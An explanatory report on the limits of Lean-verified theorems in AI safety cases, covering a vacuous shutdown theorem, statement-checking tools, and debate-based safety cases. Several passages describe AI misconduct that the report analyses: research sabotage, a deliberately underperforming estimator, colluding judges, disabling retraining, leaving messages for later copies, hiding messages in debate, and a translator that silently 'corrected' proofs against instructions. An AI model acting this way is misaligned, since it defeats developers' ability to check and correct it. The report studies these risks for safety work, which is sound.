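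- A: The agent is useful, so it values working above stopping.
- B: It has something against disobedience, so it values working after an order to halt less than working when nobody has given one.
- C: It loses nothing by obeying, so it values stopping on an order exactly as much as working without one.

```lean
inductive Signal | quiet | halt
inductive Act | work | stop

structure Agent where
  value  : Signal → Act → Int
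  choice : Signal → Act
  best   : ∀ s a, value s a ≤ value s (choice s)

theorem shuts_down (g : Agent)
    (A : ∀ s, g.value s .stop < g.value s .work)
    (B : g.value .halt .work < g.value .quiet .work)
    (C : g.value .halt .stop = g.value .quiet .work) :
    g.choice .halt = .stop := by
  have h := A .halt
  exfalso
  omega
```

Each condition sounds like something a designer would want, and any two of them can hold together. All three can't. Write v(halt, stop) for the value of stopping after an order, and so on. Then A, B and C give, in that order:

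v(halt, stop) < v(halt, work) < v(quiet, work) = v(halt, stop)

The theorem's assumptions about the agent require a number to be smaller than itself. In the proof, `exfalso` replaces the conclusion with the goal of deriving a contradiction, and `omega`, a tactic for arithmetic, finds one. The kernel accepts this proof, and would also accept it for the theorem that every such agent keeps working after the order. Both theorems are true because no such agent exists.

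The mistake is the `∀ s` in condition A. The author wanted the agent to prefer working while nobody has told it to stop, but wrote that it prefers working in every situation. Suppose the developer restricts A to the quiet case. Then this agent meets all three conditions:

| | Value of working | Value of stopping | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet | 1 | 0 | Work |
| Order to halt | 0 | 1 | Stop |

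An example of an agent that meets all the conditions, called a witness, shows that the theorem is not vacuous, because conditions that hold for something cannot contradict each other. The developer can add a second theorem to the challenge file, stating that some agent meets A, B and C, and require the AI system to prove that as well. This second theorem has no proof under the original conditions. With A restricted, both theorems have proofs, and the shutdown theorem now covers actual agents. After an order, stopping is worth more to such an agent than working, so it must stop if it chooses the option it values most.

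Building a witness takes seconds here but can be hard in other cases. *The LeBrun–Salamon conjecture is true in dimensions up to 56* (Daura Serrano, Gohr and colleagues, 2026) partly formalizes a theorem about a class of curved spaces, taking up to 17 results from the literature as explicit hypotheses. Mathematicians know examples of these spaces, but somebody has to construct one in Lean to show that the Lean definitions and all the hypotheses are consistent.

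A witness also doesn't show whether "shuts down" is defined well. In the file, it means that the agent chooses the option called `stop` after the signal called `halt`. An agent could satisfy this definition even if it copied itself to another server before stopping, or prevented most orders from arriving. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) splits the idea into several requirements: the agent shuts down when asked, has no incentive to prevent the request, doesn't try to press its own shutdown button, and builds only sub-agents and successors that also respect shutdown commands. The file's theorem covers only the first. The kernel can't supply the others, because a definition makes no claim that could be proved.

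### How often statements go wrong

Benchmarks for theorem provers are a good place to count such errors, because each problem pairs an informal text with a Lean statement. Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automated checkers over 13 released versions of five widely used benchmarks, 10,318 problems in all. Most of the checkers look for a risky pattern, such as division by a term that might be zero (Lean defines x/0 as 0). They then try to prove that the risky case can't occur, and report a finding if the attempt fails.

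The checkers produced 4,833 findings. Most are warnings, but 398 are machine-certified issues, such as counterexamples, vacuous theorems and unsound axioms. Half of the 398 are axioms in one benchmark, ProverBench. Neither total gives an error rate, because the 13 versions include copies and revisions of the same problems. The checkers also miss errors that can't be found without understanding the mathematics, including most missing hypotheses.

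The researchers tried using language models to find those errors in 92 problems whose defects were already known. GPT-5.2 caught 91% of the errors, but only 24% of the errors it flagged were real. Both models they tested were poor at judging whether the Lean encoding preserved the mathematical intent. GPT-5.2 is no longer current, so newer models may do better.

Ammanamanchi and colleagues also describe how Aristotle, an AI prover, solved a Lean version of a problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The Lean version was weaker than Erdős had intended, and nobody noticed until Aristotle found a trivial proof. People were suspicious because an open Erdős problem should be hard. Nobody knows how hard a new theorem about shutdown should be, so people might welcome an easy proof of one without suspecting the formal statement.

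Zhang, Lee and Liu (2026), in *AI4SLT*, report a case closer to alignment. They built a Lean library of about 30,000 lines for statistical learning theory, the mathematics of how well a model trained on a sample will do on new data. People designed the proof strategies, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the proofs, and the work took about 500 hours of supervision. Three false statements survived several rounds of the AI's own review:

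- One needed a limit on how fast the number of small balls required to cover a set grows as the balls shrink. The hypotheses guaranteed only that the number was finite.
- One was an either-or claim that fails for certain parameter values.
- One used a rectangle as an upper bound for the area under a curve, which is not safe if the curve can rise and fall.

A person found all three by constructing counterexamples. Until then, the agent had kept reporting `sorry` and proposing ever more drastic rewrites of the proof. Zhang and colleagues call a successful proof of a false statement the most dangerous failure they met, but the agent never completed a proof in these cases, and couldn't have with a sound kernel. The AI was poor at reviewing statements, but the stuck proofs were a clue. A statement that was true but too weak would have given no such clue. Zhang and colleagues recommend that people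 review every target statement before anyone tries to prove it, and recheck a statement if its `sorry` persists.

### The reviews of OpenAI's ten results

The ten results that OpenAI published in August 2026 resemble what a safety case might receive, because the same model found the arguments and translated them into Lean. *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) examines the reviews that people had written by 27 August. It distinguishes three claims: the formal claim is the proposition in Lean, the published claim is the theorem in the manuscript, and the advertised claim is the wider achievement that people credit to the result. Lean verifies only the formal claim. Whether that claim matches the published one depends on what the two statements mean, and whether the advertised claim is fair depends on scope, earlier work and credit. For Chapter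 5, for example, reviewers thought the theorem very likely correct but wanted the manuscript to separate the new result from the established methods behind it.

The record has 18 assessments of individual chapters, at least one for each, and none reports a confirmed, unresolved substantive error in a main result. The largest reservation concerns Chapter 8, which proves an inequality from a conjecture about volumes. One reviewer asked for minor revisions, and the other asked for major ones because several analytic steps were too compressed to check independently. Sienicki and Sienicki class the chapter as "verification incomplete", meaning that nobody has refuted or fully verified it. OpenAI's files list no `sorry` in the Lean proof of any main result, including this one, so the reservation concerns the written argument. If the Lean statement turned out to differ from the published theorem,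 the reservation would bear on whether that theorem is true.

In Chapter 6, an early audit mistakenly objected that a condition in a proof about quantum games was reversed. The manuscript's formula contains the probability of failure, marked by a bar over a symbol. The software that extracted the text from the PDF had dropped the bar, which turned failure into success. The objection was reasonable for the altered formula, which has a counterexample, but the auditors withdrew it after they looked at the typeset page. Anyone who compares a claim with a formal statement should work from the originals, because converting a document can introduce errors.

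Sienicki and Sienicki organised the review project and contributed to it, including the audit of Chapter 6, so they are not independent of the record they assess. They also disclose that generative AI helped with the writing and checking. They did not reconstruct the ten proofs, and Chapters 4, 6 and 9 had only one assessment each. Some reviewers compared the Lean statements with the manuscript, but the audit's summary of the chapters does not include the results. The clean record is encouraging about the mathematics but weak evidence that the Lean statements say what was meant.

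### Reducing the reading

To check what a theorem means, a person has to read every definition it depends on, and a large project has thousands. Lean Compass, the main feature of Yanahama and Sannai's Lean Atlas, finds the ones that matter to a chosen theorem's meaning. It treats the project as a network in which each theorem and definition links to the ones it uses. Starting from the chosen theorem, it follows links in statements and in the bodies of definitions, because both can change what the theorem means. It ignores links that occur only in the proof of a theorem. This is safe because the kernel has checked the proofs, and a lemma used only in a proof can't change the theorem's meaning.

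This cut the list from 227 items to 14 for the main theorem of a project on Brownian motion, and from 1,963 to 5 for Carleson's theorem, a result about Fourier series. The average reduction was 94–99% in three projects that consist mostly of proofs, but only 27.3% in one about the security of a digital signature scheme, where definitions make up much more of the work. The reduction for an alignment theorem would probably be closer to the signature project's, since terms such as "agent", "honest" and "backdoor" need new definitions that rest on other new definitions. The list for the shutdown theorem can't be shortened at all.

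Yanahama and Sannai counted items rather than hours of reading, and they assumed that mathlib's definitions are right. Lean Compass gives the reader only a list, so someone could read every line of the shutdown theorem and still not see that A, B and C clash.

LeanTrail, which Venturim and colleagues built, starts from the paper instead and looks for the Lean version of each result. A program extracts the paper's definitions and theorems and retrieves the 20 most similar Lean declarations for each. A language model then judges whether one of them is equivalent to the paper's version or only a partial match. Another program traces whether the proof depends on `sorry`. The model isn't given that result, so although it can misjudge what a statement means, it can't make an unproved theorem count as proved.

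On 98 items from three projects, LeanTrail gave the right status for about 92% with either of two models as the judge. Of the items that Gemini 3.8 Flash reported as fully formalized, 17.9% were not. GPT-6 Sol never made that mistake, but it recognised only about half of the fully formalized items. Only seven of the 98 items were fully formalized, so these two figures rest on a handful of cases. GPT-6 Sol's mistakes are better for a safety case because they lead to extra reading rather than false confidence. LeanTrail treats the paper as correct, so it can't detect a mistake that the paper and the Lean file share.

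Automated tests can find errors that readers overlook. A program can search for values that make the theorem false, or try to derive a contradiction from its hypotheses. Mei and Douglas (2026), in *Beyond LLM Judge*, used such tests while formalizing a reference work on mathematical functions. They began with back-translation, in which one model translates the Lean statement into English without seeing the comments and another compares the translation with the source. A formula about the zeros of the Fresnel integrals passed this check, but a review of its proof showed that two hypotheses, about the completeness and the order of the zeros, contradicted each other. The English translation contained the same contradiction, but the judging model did not detect it.

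Mei and Douglas therefore added a test that replaces the conclusion with a meaningless placeholder and checks whether the proof still works. The proof of the shutdown theorem would still work, because it discards the conclusion. But the test can miss a vacuous theorem. Conditions B and C are enough to show that the agent stops, so an AI system could have proved the original shutdown theorem without using the contradiction between the three conditions. That proof would fail with the placeholder, so the test would not flag the theorem, even though no agent can meet all three conditions. A witness is the better safeguard because it tests the hypotheses and not one particular proof.

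The full set of checks, which also compares both sides of a formula at sample points, let fewer wrong statements through than a single model did. On Mei and Douglas's own collection, where 289 of 471 statements were wrong, 4.8% of the statements the checks accepted were wrong, compared with 15.7% for GPT-5.5 as sole judge. On ProofNet, where 204 of 367 were wrong, the rates were 9.2% and 14.8%. However, the checks also flagged correct statements as wrong, 45.1% of them in the first collection and 14.7% in ProofNet. Sampling can miss an isolated bad point or a domain that is too small, and nobody can sample both sides of a definition of "shuts down". A search for counterexamples also won't find anything wrong with a true but irrelevant statement, such as the extreme value theorem with its quantifiers swapped.

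Another approach is to have two people or AI systems formalize the same claim separately and then try to prove each version from the other. If the attempt fails, the two versions may differ in meaning, and someone has to check whether they do. *Beyond Compilation* (2026) notes that one informal claim can have several faithful Lean versions, so a difference in wording alone is not an error.

Proving that two formal versions imply each other can still mislead. Once both versions have proofs, each follows trivially from the other, because a true statement follows from anything. The comparison is therefore more useful for definitions, where a prover would have to show that two definitions of "shuts down" pick out the same agents. A contradictory version implies everything, so it looks like the strongest candidate. *Safe Autoformalization* (2026), which compares candidates by what they imply,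 describes a check that removes contradictory ones, but its implementation leaves the check out. Two AI systems may also produce matching versions because they learned the same mistake.

### When the AI also writes the specification

Apart from the searches for counterexamples and contradictions, these checks need something to compare the Lean statement with. If an AI system invents a definition of "honest strategy", states a theorem about it and writes the English summary, there is no earlier claim to compare the statement with. LeanTrail and back-translation would both check the model's Lean against the model's own English. A match would show that the model is consistent, but it could be consistent and still misunderstand what people wanted.

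The alignment literature offers some claims to formalize, but they are loosely stated. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (2026) considers giving an AI the goal of shutting itself down, and contains an "informal theorem" that people will then never create an AI with a dangerous set of capabilities. It assumes, among other things, that an AI able to break out of its inner sandbox will do so at once and press the shutdown button, and that people will then stop building stronger systems. The conclusion follows in a few lines. Nearly all the substance is in the assumptions, so the theorem's value depends on how the person formalizing them defines "dangerous", "break out" and "stronger". The labelling scheme in *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* (2026) includes the verdict "not decidable" for sources too vague to settle whether a formal version is faithful, which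 would fit many alignment claims today.

An AI translator may not report such problems. In *LeanSide* (2026), experts compared steps from students' proofs with the Lean versions that an AI had written. They judged the Lean version unfaithful for 18 of 1,038 correct steps and 22 of 117 incorrect ones. In 12 cases, a student had made a small slip, such as multiplying matrices of incompatible sizes. The Lean version wouldn't compile with the slip, so the system corrected it, although its instructions were to preserve the student's meaning even when the student was wrong. If this happened to an argument in a safety case, readers would wrongly think that Lean had confirmed the argument they had read, rather than a corrected version of it.

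A prompt in *AI-Assisted Auto-formalization for Trustworthy Scientific Computing* (2026) goes further by forbidding the AI to weaken a hypothesis, pick definitions that make the goal vacuous or prove a weaker result instead. It adds that "a faithful sorry is worth more than a dishonest theorem." This is sensible, but the students' repaired slips show that a system can break such instructions while trying to produce something that compiles.

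Keeping to the source can also be a mistake, because the source may be wrong or incomplete. When Mejari and colleagues formalized a lemma from a standard textbook on system identification, Lean rejected a step that changed the order of an infinite double sum. They found that the lemma holds with probability one but not for every sequence of noise, a qualification that the textbook omits. Of the 227 textbook problems in *Beyond Compilation*, 18 were false as written or had lost context during extraction. In such cases somebody has to decide what the theorem should mean, and in a safety case that should be the people who will rely on it.

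For the shutdown theorem, the developer could write a plain description of what they want and a list of cases before the AI system starts. An agent that stops and stays stopped should count as shutting down, but one that blocks the operator's signal or copies itself elsewhere before stopping should not. Each case becomes a small theorem that has to hold under any proposed definition. The developer could not write down the case of the copying agent in the model above, because `work` and `stop` are the only actions, and this is enough to show that the model is too simple.

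If the developer doesn't trust the AI system, people should also write the top-level statement themselves. They will make mistakes, but these are less likely to be the ones a dishonest author would choose. Another team, or a model from another developer, can then look for an agent that satisfies the definition but that nobody would call shut down. Every agent they find adds a case to the list. The list will never include options nobody has thought of, and a more capable system is likely to have more of them.

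## Whether the theorem's assumptions hold for the trained system

A proof shows that a theorem's conclusion holds if its assumptions hold. A safety case needs that conclusion to hold for one particular network, trained on specific data and running on specific machines.

The repaired shutdown theorem sets three conditions on how much an agent values working and stopping. A trained network has billions of numerical weights, and none of them is labelled as the value of stopping after an order. A developer who wants to apply the theorem has to claim that the network behaves as if it had such values, and that those values meet the conditions. Both claims are modelling assumptions, so Lean can't check them.

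### From program verification to Guaranteed Safe AI

The philosopher James Fetzer raised this problem for ordinary software in 1988, in *Program Verification: The Very Idea*. A programmer can prove how a program behaves on an abstract machine, because the axioms define what that machine does. But a bank's program runs on a physical computer, and only observation can show whether that computer behaves as the axioms specify. Many computer scientists reacted angrily, some because they thought Fetzer was refuting a claim nobody had made.

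The gap between a theorem's assumptions and the real system is much wider for a trained network than for most software, because nobody designs the network to match the agent in the theorem. Engineers do design processors to match an abstract machine and test them against it, which keeps the gap tolerable for most software.

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, made the gap an explicit part of the design. They proposed that developers give an AI system a quantitative safety guarantee built from three components:

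- A world model describes mathematically how the system affects the outside world, including what the developers are unsure about.
- A safety specification describes which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier produces a proof, or a bound on the probability of failure, that other people can audit.

The guarantee holds relative to the world model, so Fetzer's question becomes whether the world model is right. Dalrymple and colleagues want it to cover every future effect that matters to the specification and, where feasible, to allow for more possibilities than can occur. Suppose a warehouse robot must never hit a person. Nobody can predict where people will walk, but a world model can allow for movement in any direction at up to three metres per second. A proof that the robot always stops in time then covers every path within that limit. The developer still has to check, for example, whether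 anyone in the warehouse runs faster than that and whether the brakes work as the model assumes.

This approach is much less useful for a system that writes research papers. If the world model allowed for every possible reader reaction, the developer could prove almost nothing. If it left some reactions out, the developer would need evidence that those reactions never happen.

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, thinks the difficulty is general. Physics, chemistry and biology are far from having complete sets of symbolic rules, and even with such rules a prover would need accurate data about the starting conditions. At best, he expects guarantees about rough approximations over short periods.

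Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintained a widely used testing library for Python, makes a related objection in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. In his view, the three components only move the problem, because the developer then has to convince people that the world model matches the world. He would rather developers spent the time on threat modelling, which means listing what could go wrong and why they think it would or wouldn't. He also criticises a proposal by Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro to require DNA synthesis machines to prove that the DNA they make is safe for humans. He thinks this would need a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

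Supporters reply that engineers have no complete physics of a bridge either. Engineers use design rules and know the range in which the rules work, and people rely on the resulting bridges every day. An AI system could supply a design along with a Lean proof that it follows the rules, and anyone could check the proof without trusting the AI. Supporters add that most of what they want to verify is mundane, such as software, hardware and records of where components came from.

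But the rules work because the people who follow them want the bridge to stand. Someone who wanted it to collapse could search for a design that obeyed every rule and still fell down. A safety case has to allow for an AI system that might be doing this, so its rules need to withstand a designer looking for gaps.

Hatfield-Dodds considers the weights of neural networks far too numerous to reason about. Tegmark suggests a different approach in the talk *Provably Safe AI*. In his toy example, an automated method studied a network that had learned to add numbers, then wrote the algorithm it found as Python code. The researchers used Dafny, a verification language, to prove that the algorithm adds any numbers correctly. A developer who runs the proved code instead of the network needs no assumption about the weights. But Hatfield-Dodds doubts that explicit software will match machine learning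 at the tasks machine learning does best, and people want alignment theory mostly for those tasks.

### A verified program with two bugs

Verified software also depends on assumptions that its proofs don't cover. Ten AI agents wrote lean-zip, a version of the compression library zlib, and proved it correct in Lean. One of its main theorems is that compressing data smaller than a gigabyte and then decompressing it returns the original.

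In the spring of 2026, Kiran Gopinathan had Claude spend a weekend attacking a program that had been verified in Lean. Gopinathan first removed the theorems and documentation so that Claude would not know the code was verified. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (Gopinathan, 2026) reports almost 106 million test runs, which revealed no memory error in the verified code but two bugs outside it.

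One bug was in lean-zip's code for reading archive files, for which nobody had written a theorem. The code accepted any size listed in an archive's header. If the header of a 156-byte file listed a size of several exabytes, lean-zip crashed while trying to reserve that much memory.

The other fault was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that every compiled Lean program relies on. To store n bytes, the runtime reserved n + 24. On a 64-bit machine, sums wrap around to zero at 2⁶⁴, so for n = 2⁶⁴ − 1 the total was 23. The runtime then reserved about 23 bytes for a program that could write far more. Every version of Lean up to that point had the fault.

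Proving more theorems about lean-zip could have exposed the archive bug, but it would not have exposed the runtime bug. Lean's logic describes byte arrays that always have the room they need, which is a modelling assumption about the real machine. Testing the whole program found both bugs within days, partly because a crash is easy to recognise, but a dishonest research result is much harder to recognise.

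### The utility theorem and an AI's preferences

Li (2025), in *From Axioms to Algorithms*, formalized the von Neumann–Morgenstern utility theorem in Lean and describes the result as a rigorous foundation for applications that include AI alignment. The theorem is about preferences between lotteries, which assign a probability to each outcome, such as a 20% chance of a car and an 80% chance of cash. It assumes four axioms:

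- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: the agent's preferences never run in a circle.
- Continuity: if a lottery lies between a better and a worse one, some mixtures of those two beat it and others lose to it.
- Independence: mixing two lotteries with the same third one doesn't change which of the two the agent prefers.

If the agent's preferences satisfy the axioms, we can assign each outcome a number, its utility, so that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher average utility.

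To apply the theorem to an AI system, a developer would have to assume that the system has stable preferences over lotteries that satisfy the axioms. The developer could test this by offering the system many pairs of lotteries, worded in different ways, and checking whether its choices are consistent. Li notes that people's choices can violate independence, and a model trained on human writing might do the same. Even a system that satisfied every axiom would only be maximising the average of some number, and the theorem would apply equally to a system that valued deceiving its developers.

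The axioms also contain an error, at least as Li prints them. Suppose an agent prefers a car to nothing. The printed continuity axiom allows the middle of its three lotteries to be the car itself, so it requires the agent to strictly prefer some gamble between the car and nothing to the car for certain. The independence axiom implies that the agent strictly prefers the car to any such gamble. Only an agent that is indifferent between all lotteries can satisfy both axioms, so the theorem covers no agent with a strict preference. The usual version of continuity avoids this by requiring the middle lottery to be strictly between the best and the worst. Looking for an example agent that satisfies the axioms and has at least one strict preference would have revealed the error.

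### The debate game

Debate is a better test of how much a safety case can rely on a theorem, because its theorems are about training and people have already drafted a safety case based on them. In debate, two AI systems argue about the answer to a question, a judge decides who is right, and training rewards the winner. The judge can be much weaker than the debaters because the debaters narrow their dispute to a small point.

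Suppose one debater, the author, writes a long software change, and the other, the critic, claims that one function returns the wrong value. The author traces the function step by step. The critic disputes one step, which calls a library, and the author cites the library's documentation. The critic replies that the company runs a different version of the library. The judge now only needs to look up the version number and can ignore the rest of the code.

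The original 2018 theory assumed debaters with unlimited computing power. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2024) designed protocols in which the honest debater needs only a polynomial number of steps, which grows moderately with the size of the problem, even if a dishonest debater uses exponentially many. *Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization* documents a machine-checked proof of the main theorem. Irving (2023) called the result "a fairly simple theorem" when he announced the Lean version in *Formalizing a theoretical AI safety result*. The protocols require the debaters to write out the whole argument, including the parts that nobody disputes.

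In recursive debate, the debaters write out only the disputed branch of the argument, which gives a dishonest debater a way to win. Let x be the product of two secret prime numbers, each hundreds of digits long. A quick test shows that x is not prime, but nobody knows an efficient way to find its factors. The dishonest debater claims that x is prime, splits the numbers from 2 to the square root of x into ten ranges, and claims that none of them contains a factor. The opponent knows that exactly one of the ten claims is false but can't tell which. If the opponent challenges one at random, the dishonest debater splits that range into ten more, and so on. The judge will probably end up checking a range with no factor in it, and the dishonest debater will win.

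This is an obfuscated argument, meaning that both sides know it has a flaw but neither can find it with the computing power they have. Such arguments first appeared in debate experiments, so they are more than a theoretical worry.

### The prover-estimator theorem

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give the second debater an easier job. It no longer has to find the flaw and only has to estimate how likely each sub-claim is to be true. The game goes like this:

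1. The prover answers a yes-or-no question. The estimator gives a probability that the right answer is yes, and the prover earns a small opening reward that is larger, on average, the more the estimate favours its answer.
2. The prover bets on whether the estimator's figure is too high or too low, or declines to bet, and breaks the claim into a few sub-claims.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the sub-claims, and these imply a new probability for the claim itself. The prover gains the difference between the old and new figures if it bet in the right direction and loses it if it bet in the wrong one.
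4. The prover picks one sub-claim, and the two repeat steps 2 and 3 for it with higher stakes.
5. At the bottom, the judge assesses a small piece of evidence directly, and this verdict settles the last bet.

In the prime number example, the estimator can predict that x is almost certainly not prime, that exactly one of the ten ranges contains a factor, and that each range has a 10% chance of containing it. These estimates are consistent with each other. The prover can't find a range where the estimate is badly wrong, so it earns almost nothing from the bets, and it misses most of the opening reward because its answer was false.

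A dishonest estimator can exploit small errors too. Suppose a claim is true and rests on four true sub-claims. If the claim needs all four, the estimator can give it a probability of 80% and each sub-claim 95%, because four separate 5% chances of failure can add up to 20%. If any three are enough, the claim fails only when at least two sub-claims fail together, so the estimator can lower its probability only to 90% with the same errors.

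Brown-Cohen and colleagues call a decomposition ρ-stable if errors of at most ε in the probabilities of the sub-claims change the result with probability at most ρε. In the example, ρ is 4 when the claim needs all four sub-claims and 2 when any three are enough. Mathematical proofs do badly on this measure because one wrong step invalidates the whole proof. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that future protocols could use Lean proofs for mathematical sub-claims and debate for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

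The main theorem compares what honest and dishonest provers earn. Let d be the number of levels in the decomposition.

- If the prover can answer every sub-claim and the decomposition is ρ-stable, an honest prover earns at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ on average, whatever the estimator does.
- For every prover there is an estimator that limits the prover's average earnings to P/ρᵈ⁺¹ + η, where P is the share of questions the prover answers correctly and η is a margin that shrinks as the estimator gets larger.

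Wrong answers therefore cost the prover money. The limit on a dishonest prover doesn't require stability. So if only unstable decompositions are available, the protocol fails to support some true answers but doesn't reward false ones.

A second theorem applies this to an equilibrium in which the prover commits to a strategy and the estimator then responds to it. The prover answers more than a share 1 − 5ε of the questions correctly if two conditions hold. First, each side's strategy must earn a reward within ε/ρᵈ⁺¹ of the best it could get. Second, the prover must be able to answer all the sub-claims and to use a stable decomposition, each on all but a share ε/ρᵈ⁺¹ of the questions.

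These margins are narrow. For an accuracy of 95% with five levels, ε is 1%. If ρ is 2, answerability and stability may each fail on at most one question in 6,400. If ρ is 4, the limit is about one in 410,000. The theorem's conditions are only sufficient, so training might succeed under looser ones, but then the safety case could no longer cite the theorem.

The bound on the estimator's size grows exponentially with the number of sub-claims at each step, so the prover has to keep that number small. The proof shows only that a suitable estimator exists. Its construction starts from uniform guesses and corrects them whenever the prover could tell them from the true answers. Nobody could run this construction, because every correction requires those answers.

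The first preprint, from June 2025, had an error in its main theorem. Its definition of stability used conditional probabilities of the sub-claims, but the corrected definition uses their marginal probabilities (the probability of each sub-claim by itself). Three of the current authors found and repaired the error, and the revised version is dated July 2026. A safety case written between the two versions could have relied on the faulty one. A Lean proof is good at preventing this sort of mistake.

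### The safety case built on debate

Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) describe *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* as the first safety case sketch to use theory about training, instead of test results, as its central evidence. The sketch concerns an AI agent that does AI research inside the company that built it. The main danger is that the agent sabotages the research, for example by reporting false results.

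The agent works in a datacentre with no outside connection. Developers send in a question that would take a person 5 to 15 days. The agent works on it for perhaps 12 hours and returns something like a research paper, and then the developers reset the datacentre. A separate copy of the model answers researchers' questions but can't run code.

The safety case makes four claims:

1. Training has brought the agent close to a global equilibrium of the debate game.
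2. Close to such an equilibrium, the agent gives wrong answers in at most a small fraction of cases.
3. The error rate stays below a set limit during deployment.
4. At that error rate, the agent cannot cause an unacceptable outcome.

Buhl and colleagues say that the argument is not strong with current techniques, and they left the evidence for some steps blank. The prover-estimator protocol was still unpublished when they wrote.

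Now suppose that an AI system had supplied the prover-estimator theorem with a proof that passed every kernel, and that people had read the definitions and found them faithful. The theorem would support much of claim 2, but its terms would still have to match things in the company:

| In the theorem | In the company |
|---|---|
| Questions from a fixed distribution | The questions and decisions that the agent meets, which change over time |
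| An oracle that returns human judgements in one step | An AI model that imitates human judges |
| A correct answer, defined through the oracle | A true answer |
| A set of possible strategies | The networks that training can reach from the starting model |
| An approximate equilibrium | The weights at which the developers stopped training |

### Evidence that training is near equilibrium

Developers can watch the rewards level off and check that the outputs look reasonable. This is evidence of a local equilibrium, in which small changes to either debater no longer help it, but the theorem assumes a global one, in which even a large change would not help much.

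It is also unclear whether ordinary training can find a global equilibrium in a reasonable time. Buhl and colleagues point out that efficient methods exist for games small enough to list every strategy in a table, but debate is not such a game, so they call this weak evidence. They think the most likely failure is exploration hacking, one of the gaps Pfau listed, though they call this mostly a hunch. To rule it out, they want exploration guarantees, which are evidence that a model is not passing up large rewards, but nobody knows how to get robust ones. Their ideas include training a second model to predict the returns from further exploration, and using the best of many samples from a trusted model to estimate how much reward a debater should have found.

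Another suggestion is to freeze the prover and keep training the estimator. If the prover's reward hardly falls, the estimator was probably close to its best response already. By the theorem, when the estimator is close to its best response, the prover's average reward can be close to 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ only if nearly all its answers are correct. A prover that avoids good strategies would earn less, and the developers would see the shortfall, so they would not have to show separately that the prover had explored everything.

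The remaining danger is that the estimator deliberately underperforms. The prover would then keep earning high reward while giving false answers, and the developers would mistake that reward for evidence of honesty. In the sketch, the agent plays both sides during training, so a deceptive model could play the estimator badly on purpose. Further training of the same estimator might not help if the model avoids exploring during that training too. A better check would be for another team to train its own estimator against the frozen prover, starting from a different model if possible, and to judge the results itself.

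The measurement would also have to be very precise. With ρ at 2 and five levels, a prover that is always right earns 1/64 on average, and one that is right 95% of the time can earn only about 0.0008 less. The theorem allows the payoff of a single debate to be anywhere between −1 and 1. If payoffs varied that much, detecting the difference would take well over a million debates. No company will pay people to judge that many, so the sketch uses a simulated judge.

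### Evidence about the judges

The theorem defines the correct answer as the one that a full examination of the argument would support, and treats the oracle's judgement as true wherever it applies. It does not assume that the judges are right, so if they share a mistaken belief, a prover that is honest in the theorem's sense will give the mistaken answer. The safety case therefore needs the modelling assumption that a full examination by these judges would mostly produce true answers. Lean could not detect that this assumption was missing.

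Occasional errors matter less if the argument is stable. Suppose an argument splits each claim into four sub-claims, over five levels, so that it ends in 1,024 pieces of evidence. Suppose also that each verdict on a piece of evidence has an independent 0.1% chance of being wrong. If the conclusion needs every piece, the chance of at least one wrong verdict is about 64%. If any three of the four sub-claims are enough to support each claim, the chance of a wrong conclusion is at most 2⁵ × 0.1%, or 3.2%.

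Systematic errors are more dangerous, because training can teach a prover to exploit the points on which judges are reliably wrong. For example, a prover can use the same word in different senses in different sub-claims. Each sub-claim is true by itself, and a judge who sees only one won't notice the change. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that prover-estimator debate does not prevent this, although some other protocols do by letting debaters cross-examine each other.

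Developers can compare judges' verdicts with known answers in mathematics, but people who judge mathematics well may still judge research plans badly. In fields without known answers, developers can look for known biases but may miss others. Nobody knows how low the rate of systematic error has to be. The experts who assess this evidence will probably share some of the judges' blind spots, so it would be worth including people from other disciplines and paying them to find arguments that fool the judges.

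The safety case needs separate evidence that the simulated judge reproduces what people would have said. The judge could deliberately misrepresent their judgement, perhaps in collusion with the system it is judging. Buhl and colleagues suggest tests to show that the judge model is incapable of such deception, but they aren't sure the argument would work for a sufficiently capable judge.

### Evidence that behaviour persists in deployment

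The theorem is about averages over the questions used in training. In deployment the agent will get other questions, and it may behave differently if it can tell that training is over. In the sketch, training therefore never ends. The agent's answers and actions continue to go through debate, and the developers retrain the model at regular intervals. The final paper gets a stricter check. A version of the model trained for the purpose debates the paper several times, and the developers use the paper only if it passes every time.

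Much of the evidence that the theorem's assumptions hold comes from ordinary engineering. Logs can show that the debates took place, that retraining was frequent enough and that every copy of the model received the update. Security engineers can inspect the system, and outside inspectors can confirm that the company follows its own procedure. The developers also have to show that the agent can't switch the retraining off.

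Retraining corrects mistakes only after the agent has made them, so claim 4 has to hold as well. If the agent makes 10,000 decisions in one run with 95% accuracy, 500 of them could be wrong. The theorem doesn't limit how harmful each one is, and Buhl and colleagues cautiously assume the worst about all of them. The safety case then has to show that sabotage would take more than 500 bad decisions. Buhl and colleagues expect to get the number needed for sabotage from threat modelling, the method Hatfield-Dodds recommended in place of a world model. The people doing the threat modelling have to anticipate what a slightly superhuman system might try.

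In some settings, no such figure is available. The coding model from the start of the report could do serious damage with a single backdoor, so a bound on its average error rate would be nearly useless. Buhl and colleagues limit their sketch to cases where a few mistakes are tolerable, and concede that the most dangerous superhuman systems probably won't qualify.

The calculation also assumes that the agent can't spread its sabotage over many runs. Resetting the datacentre is supposed to prevent this, provided the agent can't interfere with the reset or leave messages for later copies of itself.

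### Correct answers with a hidden message

Debate itself might provide a channel for messages. In September 2026, Holland, Zhu and Xue showed in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that a debater can win with correct answers while passing on information unrelated to the question. They studied the doubly-efficient protocol, whose main theorem has a Lean proof.

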